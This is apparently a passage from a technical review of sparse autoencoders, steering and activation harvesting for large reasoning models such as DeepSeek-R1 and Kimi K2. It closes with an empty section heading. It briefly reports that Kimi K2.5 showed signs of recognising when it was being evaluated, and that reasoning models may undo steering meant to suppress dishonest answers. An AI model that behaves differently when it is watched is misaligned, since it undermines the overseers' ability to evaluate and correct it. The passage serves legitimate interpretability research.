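Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but on R1 steering worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Language models also tend to have attention sinks, which are tokens with far stronger activations than normal. These normally appear at the very start of a response, but in R1 they appeared towards the end of the opening phrase. The mix of active latents also shifted sharply between the prompt and opening phrase and the rest of the reasoning trace, and again at the final answer.

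Goodfire hypothesises that R1 treats the opening of its reasoning trace as part of the prompt because such phrases appeared so often in training. More than 95% of its English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". One could test this directly by making R1 begin its trace with another phrase and checking whether steering then works from the start, but Goodfire reports no such experiment.

Goodfire also found an unexpected effect when it steered some of R1's features too strongly. As the strength rose, R1 first showed the steered behaviour, then returned to its original behaviour, and only then became incoherent. In an ordinary model, turning up a dog feature makes the output more and more about dogs until it stops making sense, with no return to the original behaviour in between. Goodfire's demonstrations include a feature labelled "Division", which it turned up while R1 answered "What is 1024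 times 2?", and one labelled "Answer Quickly", which shortened R1's thinking about the meaning of life. In both, steering worked at only some of the available strengths.

Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly recognises when its activations are in a confused state and corrects course. Reasoning models often backtrack when an approach isn't working, so their training might reward some sensitivity to their own internal state. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Goodfire had not seen the effect in models without reasoning training, but it says it had not systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it. The natural comparison is DeepSeek-V3, which lacks most of R1's reasoning training. If V3 also returned to its original behaviour under strong steering, Goodfire's explanation would be much less plausible. Steering R1 equally strongly in a random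 direction would show whether the effect depends on the feature.

Given these findings, a failed steering experiment on R1 does not prove that a direction's label is wrong. The steering could have begun a few tokens too early or been too strong, so an experimenter would have to try several starting points and strengths before rejecting the label. Goodfire also concludes that if reasoning models in general can undo changes to their activations, safety tasks such as suppressing dishonest answers may need more sophisticated methods than adding a direction.

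### Why Kimi needed a modified inference server

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the Kimi K2 models have a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's and 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. Willison notes that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking to run with four-bit weights. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up about 520 gigabytes and fits on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has a third fewer parameters but uses one byte per weight, so it needs nine of these GPUs.

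Researchers normally collect activations with a hook, a short function that runs whenever a layer finishes and saves its output. This is easy in the standard research libraries, but those are slow. Companies that serve models to the public instead use inference servers, which keep many GPUs busy with many requests at once. Goodfire modified an open-source inference server, SGLang, to collect activations, and had to work around several of the techniques that make such servers fast.

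A server handles text in two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of an existing text, such as a prompt, in parallel. During decode, it writes new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The GPUs must fetch the weights from memory again at every decoding step, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

Harvesting activations from reasoning traces doesn't require decode. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the model computes essentially the same activations when it processes a finished trace as when it generated the trace. Goodfire therefore prepared the rollouts in advance and harvested during prefill alone.

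Continuous batching complicates collecting activations. Requests reach the server at different times, and the server joins those waiting into one long row of tokens. If three texts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens arrive together, the layer outputs a single block of 12 activations, and the seventh belongs to the second token of the second text. The server prevents tokens in one text from attending to tokens in another, but the block has no gaps between texts.

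Chunked prefill also complicates work with long texts. To limit memory use, the server splits each text into pieces and processes them in separate passes. With pieces of 8,192 tokens, the activations for a 20,000-token reasoning trace would come out in three parts, and the hundredth activation in the last part would belong to token 16,484 of the trace.

Kimi also runs across eight GPUs using tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the layer's output. The GPUs then add their parts together, so each has the complete result. Goodfire captured the residual stream immediately after this addition, once it included the MLP block's output, so it needed no extra code to combine the eight parts.

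Servers can also record a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it many times. CUDA graphs make it hard for a hook to save activations selectively. They mainly speed up decode, so Goodfire did not use them.

### Moving activations off the GPU

Goodfire split the transfer of activations from GPU to disk into steps that can each run at a different speed, because a GPU that stopped for each transfer would be idle much of the time.

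The model's forward pass copies each activation into a reserved area of GPU memory, which takes little time because the data stays on the GPU. It also adds a small record to a queue, noting where the activation is, which tokens it came from and how to tell when the copy is complete. A separate thread on the CPU reads the queue, waits for the copy to finish and moves the activation to main memory. Another thread then compresses the activations and writes them to disk. Meanwhile, the model can process the next batch.

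The thread that writes to disk also splits each batched block back into separate texts. It adds each chunk's offset to recover a token's position in its original text, and labels the result with the text's identifier. This is harder because SGLang uses some of the same field names for different quantities in prefill and decode.

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the token position of each activation, since it learns from individual activations and their order is irrelevant. But people name latents by looking at the passages that activate them most. If every recorded position were off by a few hundred tokens, the passages shown for each latent would be wrong, but the reconstruction scores would be unchanged. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, gives some reason to worry about mistakes in such software. Lin compared the outputs of a new harvesting tool with those of other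 tools on more than 50 models and found incorrect outputs in several of the other tools.

### What the Kimi harvest cost

Goodfire reports a speed of 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs, and a total of six hours on ten nodes. These figures agree:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

Goodfire's comparisons with slower methods are less exact. It says that a naive speed of 100 tokens per second would have meant over a year of continuous GPU time, but the calculation gives 347 days. It also says that a naive approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week, or about 500 tokens per second on each node. The modified server is 28 times faster than that, and 140 times faster than one node running at 100 tokens per second. The 28-fold figure better measures the engineering improvement because both speeds are for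 the same hardware, though Goodfire doesn't describe the slower method in detail.

Goodfire's harvest used ten nodes of eight GPUs for six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. Amazon charged $3.93 an hour for an Nvidia H100 at the end of February 2026, according to Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* (2026), so the harvest would cost about $1,900. At the index's lowest and highest prices, $1.87 and $6.15, it would cost between $900 and $2,900. Goodfire doesn't name the GPU it used. If it was the H200, which has more memory, the harvest would cost about $3,000, based on the price of $50.44 an hour for an eight-GPU node in Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026).

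Training the dictionary probably took little compute compared with harvesting the activations. Mark Bissell, an engineer at Goodfire, mentioned 43,000 concepts in an interview about the project. With that many latents and activations as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, training takes about 6% as many operations as harvesting.

The $1,900 estimate leaves out failed runs, loading the model, the rollouts and the engineers' salaries, which must have been far higher than the GPU bill. If Kimi generated the rollouts itself, it did so in the slower decode phase, and Goodfire doesn't say how long that took. For the harvest, the usual formula gives $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about 130 GPU-hours, but Goodfire needed more than three times as many. Copying between GPUs and unpacking four-bit weights may explain some of the gap.

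The activations take up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. If Kimi's residual stream is 7,168 numbers wide, like DeepSeek-V3's, the uncompressed activations would take up 43 terabytes at two bytes per number, so compression would have saved roughly a quarter. Storing all 61 layers would take 2 petabytes. Copying the activations off each node would also be much harder. One layer requires about 200 megabytes per second, which is a light load for modern hardware, but all 61 would require 12 gigabytes per second. Goodfire's pipeline may be able to handle that, but Goodfire has reported results for only one layer.

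A team building a dictionary as large as OpenAI's for GPT-4 might need to harvest 40 billion tokens, as OpenAI did. At Goodfire's speed on Kimi, that would take about 6,300 GPU-hours ($25,000) and 440 terabytes of disk space. A well-funded academic group could pay for this if it had the software and storage.

### What the Kimi dictionary can do

Goodfire's evidence that the dictionary works is a few example features and demonstrations of steering. Bissell gave one demonstration in the interview, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. He asked Kimi to look for a bug in a large codebase and, while it was working, turned up latent 43205, which Goodfire associates with Gen Z slang. After a delay, the chain of thought and the output changed style, and Kimi kept calling its tools. Bissell said the demonstration was "thrown together hastily, pretty fragile behind the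 scenes". Other latents made Kimi more concise or changed the programming language it used.

This demonstration shows that a direction from the dictionary can change what a trillion-parameter model writes, in real time and in the middle of a task. It is much weaker evidence that steering can change the model's reasoning, because slang is easy to recognise and doesn't affect whether an argument is correct. A stronger demonstration would steer a reasoning latent, such as one for checking a calculation, and count how many more errors the model caught.

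Goodfire presents control over the chain of thought as an advantage of steering over prompting, which it says generally changes a model's outputs but not its reasoning trace. It doesn't test this claim, and R1 tends to open its trace by restating the user's question, which suggests that prompts influence reasoning traces at least to some degree. A useful test would compare steering Kimi to be concise with asking it to be concise. In the same interview, Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said that steering in the company's first commercial product had worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning.

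As with R1, Goodfire published no measure of reconstruction quality for Kimi. It mentions rollouts but doesn't otherwise describe the 3 billion tokens, so it is unclear how many came from long reasoning traces. Goodfire says tool use is one reason frontier models are hard to study, but it doesn't report collecting activations from live agent runs, in which the model reads files and reacts to the results. Saved transcripts of such runs could go through the same prefill pipeline. Nobody outside Goodfire has published a replication, and the company hasn't announced a release of the Kimi dictionary, which would make replication easier.

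Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. Its dictionaries for Meta's Llama models power Ember, its paid interpretability service, and in February 2026 it announced $150 million of new investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its throughput figures, which are specific enough to check, therefore deserve more weight than its selected examples of steering. The same commercial interest makes Deng's less flattering remarks more credible. She told Latent Space that for detecting hallucinations, harmful intent or private data, classifiers trained on raw activations had in many cases beaten those trained on sparse autoencoder latents. The exception she gave was a project for the Japanese retailer Rakuten, where the training data were noisy and the latents generalised better.

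### Public tools and missing dictionaries

Other groups no longer have to build such a server. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) introduced an open-source extension to vLLM, the main alternative to SGLang. The developers host the extension on a UK government GitHub account. It also works out which activation belongs to which request. It saves activations from only one GPU in each tensor-parallel group, because every GPU in the group holds the same residual stream, but it applies steering on all of them. In the developers' test on a 30-billion-parameter model, it collected activations 8 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library, and 45 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular interpretability tool. It ran about 20% slower than vLLM does when not collecting activations. The developers acknowledge that the result may be biased because they had tuned the tool on the cluster they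 used for the test.

They also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 examples on Kimi K2.5, the successor to the model Goodfire used. This took four and a half minutes on 16 H100s, or about 1.2 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $5 at Amazon's February price. Almost any group that can rent 16 GPUs for an afternoon could therefore probe a trillion-parameter model. The developers' reason for probing a model this large is also relevant to generalisation. They cite a study that found signs of Kimi K2.5 recognising when it was being evaluated but did not find the same in smaller models, so research on small models alone would have missed this.

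Goodfire chose not to use CUDA graphs, which probably slows decode, the phase that steering depends on. IBM's *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) keeps them and reports only a small slowdown. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar system for models of up to 70 billion parameters. It describes activation-level steering of large models as "effectively not possible" with earlier methods, but Goodfire had already steered R1 the year before, so this claim is better read as being about public tools.

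Better tools have not yet led to many dictionaries for large reasoning models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public dictionaries, includes ones for Olmo 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and an 8-billion-parameter distillation of R1. No one appears to have released a public dictionary for an open reasoning model above 100 billion parameters since Goodfire's for R1. Academic work on reasoning still tends to use much smaller models. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), for example, trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1. The largest open models have kept growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and even at four bits per weight it would need at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

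But cost doesn't explain every gap. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, uses only 5.1 billion of them per token and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Collecting its activations on a billion tokens would take about 7 hours on one H100 at 40% of peak speed, or about 26 hours at the efficiency Goodfire achieved on Kimi. Either way, the GPU time would cost around $100 or less. Yet the gpt-oss dictionaries on Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page are for the 20-billion-parameter version.

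## Training less: shared dictionaries and transcoder adapters

The compute needed to train a set of dictionaries depends on the number of dictionaries, the number of latents in each, the width of the activations and the number of training tokens. Researchers have tried to reduce each of these, mostly on models far smaller than DeepSeek-R1. One method, designed for comparing a reasoning model with its base model, learns only what reasoning training changed.

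### How a transcoder adapter works

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) studies two models with the same architecture. The base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba built for mathematics. The reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples from R1.

An ordinary transcoder also has to imitate what the layer already computed before reasoning training. A transcoder adapter, $T$, learns only the difference between the two models' MLPs:

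$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)$$

$$T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Suppose for some activation the base MLP outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the reasoning MLP outputs (2.0, 1.6). An ordinary transcoder has to produce (2.0, 1.6), while the adapter only has to produce the difference, (0, 0.6), which a single latent can do.

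To test the adapters, the team built a replacement model. They took the reasoning model, put the base model's MLP back into every layer and ran an adapter alongside each one. A layer of the replacement model computes

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}_{\text{reasoning}}(h)$$

$$h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h') + T(h')$$

The attention layers and embeddings still come from the reasoning model, so the adapters explain only the changes to the MLPs. The adapters have 8,192 latents at each of 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total.

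### Training the adapters

During training, all the original weights stay fixed and only the adapters change. The loss has four terms for accuracy and one for sparsity.

The output term is the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the replacement model and those of the reasoning model. The activation term compares their residual streams at every layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\|\hat{h}_\ell - h_\ell\|_2^2}{\|h_\ell\|_2^2}$$

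Here $\hat{h}_\ell$ is the replacement model's activation at layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ is the reasoning model's.

The other two accuracy terms are bridging losses. In the first, the replacement model runs up to some layer and the reasoning model runs the rest, and the loss measures how far the final prediction is from the reasoning model's own. In the second, the reasoning model runs first and the replacement model finishes. Doing this at all 28 layers would take a lot of compute, so each training step uses one layer chosen at random.

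The sparsity term is an L1 penalty on the latents' activations, weighted by the length of their decoder directions. Training at five penalty rates produced sets of adapters that average between 0.1 and 10 active latents per layer. Ordinary transcoders typically have 20 to 200 active per layer.

Adapters trained without the bridging losses still had very low activation error, but predictions got noticeably worse when they replaced only some of the reasoning model's layers. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that later layers can use a reconstructed activation, which is a reason for caution about dictionaries whose only published test is reconstruction error.

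The training data were 50,000 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, totalling about 380 million tokens. Unlike the text used to train most public suites, these are long chains of thought, averaging about 7,500 tokens each. The team excluded traces longer than 10,000 tokens.

Hu, Ward and colleagues don't report a compute saving, and the usual formulas suggest that the saving per token is small. With $P$ active parameters, adapter training takes about $10P$ operations per token, compared with $2P$ for harvesting. Adapter training runs the reasoning model forwards, the replacement model forwards and backwards, and parts of both again for the bridging losses. For this 7B model, the whole run takes about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or just under a day on one GPU at the speed assumed earlier. Training 28 ordinary transcoders with 65,536 latents each on a billion tokens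 would take about three times as many operations, mainly because of the extra tokens.

Transcoder adapters reduce the number of latents that people have to examine, and all of those latents concern the effect of fine-tuning. But the replacement model's activations change as the adapters learn, so a team can't collect them once and save them, and an inference server that only runs models forwards isn't enough. Memory is also a drawback, because the base model's MLPs must be loaded along with the reasoning model's. For R1, which has nearly all its parameters in its experts, that would take roughly 1.3 terabytes at one byte per parameter, before any memory for training.

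### How closely the replacement model follows the reasoning model

Some of the reasoning model's behaviour might come from its attention layers, so the replacement model's results could overstate the adapters' effect. To check, the team also tested a hybrid, the replacement model without the adapters. To set an upper limit, they fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs directly on the same traces, with no sparsity penalty. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's, over 5 million tokens, and how often its benchmark responses became repetitive.

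| Model | Different top token | Repetitive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | |
| Hybrid, no adapters | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Adapters, 0.1 latents active per layer | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Adapters, 10 latents active per layer | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Hybrid with fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The densest adapters closed 97% of the gap between the hybrid and the fine-tuned MLPs. Even the sparsest, with about three latents active per token across all 28 layers, closed about three quarters of it. The remaining 8.5% is probably due to differences in the training data, since DeepSeek used 16 times as many examples, from a different model.

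The replacement model also reasons at length, averaging about 4,000 tokens per response on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 13,000 on the much harder 2025 AIME. These lengths are close to the reasoning model's. The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added. The hybrid wrote about 1,200 tokens per response and solved 5% of the AIME problems, so the reasoning model's attention layers don't produce long reasoning without the changed MLPs.

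The adapters' main flaw is repetition. With the set of adapters that the team studied most closely, which had 1.4 latents active per layer, 17.7% of AIME responses became repetitive, compared with none from the reasoning model. The team cut these responses off where the repetition began and looked for an answer in the text before it. They suspect that repetition mostly happens on problems the model would have got wrong anyway, since accuracy varied much less between adapters than repetition did.

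### How many latents concern reasoning

GPT-5-mini classified 7,000 latents, 250 from each layer, based on the passages that activated them most and the tokens they promoted. It labelled 48% as general language and 37% as knowledge of mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% concerned behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt, checking a result or changing course, compared with 3% of the original MLP neurons in each model.

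Hu, Ward and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have worked more by adding domain knowledge than mechanisms for reasoning. They rightly call their count a rough measure. It weights every latent equally, regardless of how much each one changes the output. The instructions to GPT-5-mini also defined reasoning narrowly, putting words such as "therefore" under general language. And a latent's top passages show when the reasoning model computes something new, but not what that computation does. A latent that activates on equations might store a fact about algebra or help choose the next step of a proof, and GPT-5-mini would probably label it mathematics either way.

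### Removing the hesitation latents

The team studied the habit of writing words like "Wait" and then reconsidering. In one example, the replacement model correctly worked out that the answer to an AIME problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The team traced this prediction mostly to latents that directly promote hesitation words. These depended in part on template latents, which activate only on the formatting at the start of the conversation. Neither the answer 70 nor any latent that checks results or expresses uncertainty contributed meaningfully. At least in this case, the model seems to have produced "Wait" out of habit, not because it had detected a possible mistake.

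To test this on whole responses, they collected all 4,812 latents that had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among their ten most promoted tokens. They added 811 template latents, for a total of 5,623, or about 2.4% of all the latents.

Removing the hesitation latents reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens. Removing the template latents as well lowered it to 0.5, and average response length fell from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. As the team acknowledges, removing latents chosen for promoting hesitation words would be expected to make those words rarer, so adding latents to the hybrid, which almost never hesitates, was a better test. Template latents alone raised the frequency of "wait" to 0.2 and hesitation latents alone to 1.5, but together they raised it to 8.2, higher than with all the adapters in place. Adding or removing 50,000 random latents had a smaller effect.

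After the removal, accuracy stayed the same on MATH500, the AMC 2023 competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, even though responses were less than half as long. On the AIME, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. The size of that drop is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, with ten attempts at each, but hesitation could well be more useful on harder problems.

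The team then suppressed the same latents in the reasoning model itself. Subtracting their full contribution made the model incoherent, but subtracting half shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy than in the replacement model.

### The limits of one distilled 7B model

All these results come from a single pair of models. DeepSeek distilled the 7B model from R1 without reinforcement learning, so the model could easily have picked up "Wait" from R1's transcripts as a matter of style. In R1 itself, reinforcement learning may have preserved hesitation because it sometimes led to a reward, and that hesitation might depend more on whether something has gone wrong. Repeating the experiment on a model trained by reinforcement learning would help to settle this.

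The adapters also don't capture changes outside the MLPs. Moving from the base model to the hybrid cut the share of different top tokens from 39.2% to 28.5%, so the reasoning model's attention layers and embeddings account for a substantial part of the difference. Testing the reverse hybrid, with the reasoning model's MLPs and the base model's attention, would show whether the changed MLPs can produce reasoning on their own.

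### Crosscoders and latents that only look new

Before transcoder adapters, researchers often compared two models with a crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A crosscoder is one dictionary trained on both models at once. For each token, it reads the activations of both and computes a single set of latents, $f_j$. It then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

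Each latent therefore has two directions, one per model. If a latent's base direction has zero length, the latent contributes nothing to the base reconstruction, and researchers took this to mean that fine-tuning had introduced the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the usual L1 penalty makes a shared concept look new. The penalty for latent $j$ is

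$$\lambda f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

They call one of these problems complete shrinkage. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and a concept contributes 3 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. For each model, training picks the contribution $c$ that minimises the squared error plus $c$. This value is 0.5 below the true contribution, or zero if the true contribution is less than 0.5. The chat model gets 2.5 and the base model gets 0, so the latent looks specific to the chat model even though both models have the concept.

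The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. Suppose a concept contributes 2 to each model. One shared latent has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. Separate latents for the chat and base models have the same total penalty, so the crosscoder may learn two latents that each look specific to one model. The team found pairs like this with exactly the same direction.

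Their test for false cases, latent scaling, takes a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

They divide this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows whether shrinkage or decoupling occurred. The missing concept appears in the error after shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents have supplied it.

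Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 latents that appeared chat-only in the L1 crosscoder failed the test. The remedy is to train with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents across a whole batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise size, so training doesn't push a contribution of 0.4 down to zero. It also discourages using two separate latents where one shared latent would do, because the pair takes up two of the fixed number of places. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer latents that appeared chat-only but more that really were, including latents for false information and for several kinds of refusal.

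An L1 crosscoder could greatly exaggerate how many concepts reasoning training adds. Transcoder adapters partly avoid this problem because each latent's output is added to the base MLP's output. But they also use an L1 penalty, which could shrink small changes to zero.

A crosscoder saves labelling work, because a shared concept needs only one label, but it doesn't save compute. Its encoder and decoder handle two activations per token, so training it takes as many operations as training two ordinary dictionaries with the same number of latents each.

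### One dictionary for several layers

Training fewer dictionaries is a simpler way to save compute. Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) trains one dictionary for each group of similar layers.

They measure similarity by the average angle between two layers' activations over 10 million tokens. Each layer starts as its own group, and they repeatedly merge the two closest groups. They choose the smallest number of groups for which the largest angle within each group, averaged across groups, stays below 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a half turn. Reconstruction quality falls quickly above that threshold. They then train each group's dictionary on a billion activations, each from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

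Training one dictionary per group of layers, instead of one per layer, reduces total compute from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $G$ is the number of groups, $A$ is the compute for harvesting activations and $T$ is the compute for training one dictionary. Using six groups reduced the total by 53.7% for Pythia-1B, the largest of the three small models tested. The reduction was 42.5% for Pythia-160M and 53.3% for Pythia-410M. At a fixed ratio of latents to width, harvesting and training compute both grow in proportion to model size, so the percentage reduction should stay about the same for larger models if their layers are as similar to each other as those in the tested models.

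Sharing dictionaries reduced quality moderately. The share of variation left unexplained rose by about 1.5 percentage points, to 18.2% for Pythia-1B. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised prediction loss by 6.4%, compared with about 5.8% for separate dictionaries. Using the same reduced budget for a smaller dictionary at every layer raised it by 8.1%. Grouping layers by angle seems to matter less than sharing dictionaries, because evenly spaced groups scored 6.6% and did better than angle-based groups for Pythia-160M.

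Ghilardi and colleagues tested only the residual stream. A shared dictionary might also be less useful for tracing circuits, where researchers need to know what each layer contributes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that researchers working on shared dictionaries and layer transfer still have to establish what structure carries over between sites.

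### Starting from an existing dictionary

Layer transfer keeps one dictionary per layer but starts training each from a neighbour's trained weights, which reduces the number of tokens needed. In earlier work, some of the Group-SAE team found that this works both forwards and backwards through a model. Reconstruction gets worse as the layers get further apart and the angle between their activations grows. If every layer after the first needed a tenth of the usual tokens, a 60-layer model would take about as much training as 7 dictionaries trained from scratch, instead of 60.

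A dictionary can also be shared between versions of a model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and applied it unchanged to the chat version. The chat model predicted text almost as well with activations reconstructed by this dictionary as with those reconstructed by its own, though more latents were active. The dictionary failed on some unusually large activations, mostly at the first token of a text or at line breaks. These were less than 1% of all activations, but the errors spread to later tokens.

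Fine-tuning the base dictionary on 5 million more tokens fixed this. Its reconstruction quality then matched that of a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as many. Google DeepMind used the same approach for its Gemma 3 chat dictionaries.

A dictionary trained on a base model doesn't always transfer to the chat version. One trained on the first Gemma 2B failed on the chat model, whose weights had changed unusually far from the base model's. Transfer worked better on the later Gemma 2 2B. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a Gemma Scope dictionary raised the chat model's prediction loss by 0.886, only slightly more than the base model's 0.863, though both increases are large.

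Features may also become less interpretable even when reconstruction is good, and Kissane and colleagues did not test for this. Dictionaries for chat models seem to benefit from training methods designed for such models. The standard method joins texts together and cuts them into blocks of fixed length. *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* reports that, for a 3B Llama model, 21.1% of features scored in the top range for interpretability with its own method, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% with two versions of the standard one.

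None of these tests used a reasoning model. If a dictionary for DeepSeek-V3 could be adapted to R1 with 5 million tokens, harvesting the activations would take about six minutes on one eight-GPU node at the speed Goodfire reported for Kimi. But a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would probably not appear in that sample. Fine-tuning on this scale can adjust existing latents, but it is unlikely to find rare new concepts that the model learned in reasoning training.

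### Routing activations to small dictionaries

Switch sparse autoencoders apply the idea of a mixture-of-experts model to the dictionary. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split a dictionary into $N$ smaller ones, the experts. A small router computes a probability $p_i$ for each expert and sends the activation only to the most likely one, $i^*$:

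$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}\, E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Multiplying by the probability lets the router learn from the reconstruction error. An extra loss term spreads activations evenly across the experts so that none goes unused.

With $n$ latents in total across $N$ experts, training takes about $12dn/N$ operations per token instead of $12dn$. The saving includes the encoder's comparison of each activation with every direction, which OpenAI's sparse kernels could not reduce. For the earlier example of a 16-million-latent dictionary for a 27B model, that comparison took $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations over a billion tokens. With 64 experts it would take $2.5 \times 10^{18}$, far less than harvesting the activations.

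In tests on GPT-2 small, Switch dictionaries often reached the same error as ordinary TopK dictionaries with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. If the router sends French recipes and French contracts to different experts, for example, each expert needs its own latent for French text. Between 5% and 10% of the Switch latents were near copies of another one, compared with none in a TopK dictionary. At equal size, Switch dictionaries reconstructed activations less well, although the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

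The gap with TopK also depends on the site. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested, an eight-expert dictionary recovered 98.9% of the residual stream's prediction loss, compared with 99.1% for TopK. On the MLP output of GPT-2's layer 2, it recovered 70%, compared with 89% for TopK. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes the duplication to using one expert at a time. It proposes sending each activation to two or more experts, then keeping the largest latents across those experts.

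Turning down one copy of a duplicated feature may leave the other copies active, but Mudide and colleagues did not test whether duplicates make steering or circuit tracing harder. Routing also doesn't reduce the memory the dictionary's weights take up, although a team can put each expert on a separate GPU.

### Rank-1 reasoning adapters

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, avoided the problem of studying a large, diffuse change by training a reasoning model whose change was tiny from the start. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each. In a rank-1 LoRA, the addition consists of just two vectors, $a$ and $b$:

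$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$$

The product $a^\top x$ is a single number that measures how strongly the activation points along $a$. The model adds $b$, scaled by that number, to the output. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has 64 layers with seven such matrices each, so 448 of these numbers determine the adapter's effect on one token.

The team trained the adapter on 1,000 of R1's reasoning traces. The adapter's trained parameters number less than 0.03% of the model's total. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned all the model's parameters on the same traces. The adapter recovered 73% of the full fine-tune's improvement on the 2024 AIME, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME figure is based on only 30 problems, of which the original model solved 7 (23%), the model with the adapter 15 (50%) and the fully fine-tuned model 18 (60%).

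Training a sparse autoencoder on these 448 numbers takes very little compute. The one in the study had 3,584 latents, of which about 2,000 stayed alive. By the training formula, one pass over the 10 million tokens takes about half a second of GPU time at the speed assumed earlier, while running the model over them takes about 27 minutes. A language model judged 62% of the latents to have one clear meaning, compared with 22% of the 448 original numbers. Many latents responded to mathematical symbols, and some to words such as "Hmm".

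As with the transcoder adapters, the changes to the MLPs mattered most. The model still did better than the original without the attention parts of the adapter, but without the MLP parts it did badly on all three benchmarks, and worse than the original on one. However, the parts were trained together, so removing either could hurt performance by more than the loss of its own contribution.

Evidence that the individual directions cause particular behaviour is weaker. Steering had a visible effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and then mostly made the model write "Wait". The method also can't explain a reasoning model that already exists. It identifies one small change that is enough to produce much of the improvement, but DeepSeek's reinforcement learning may have changed R1 in quite different ways.

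### What each method reduces

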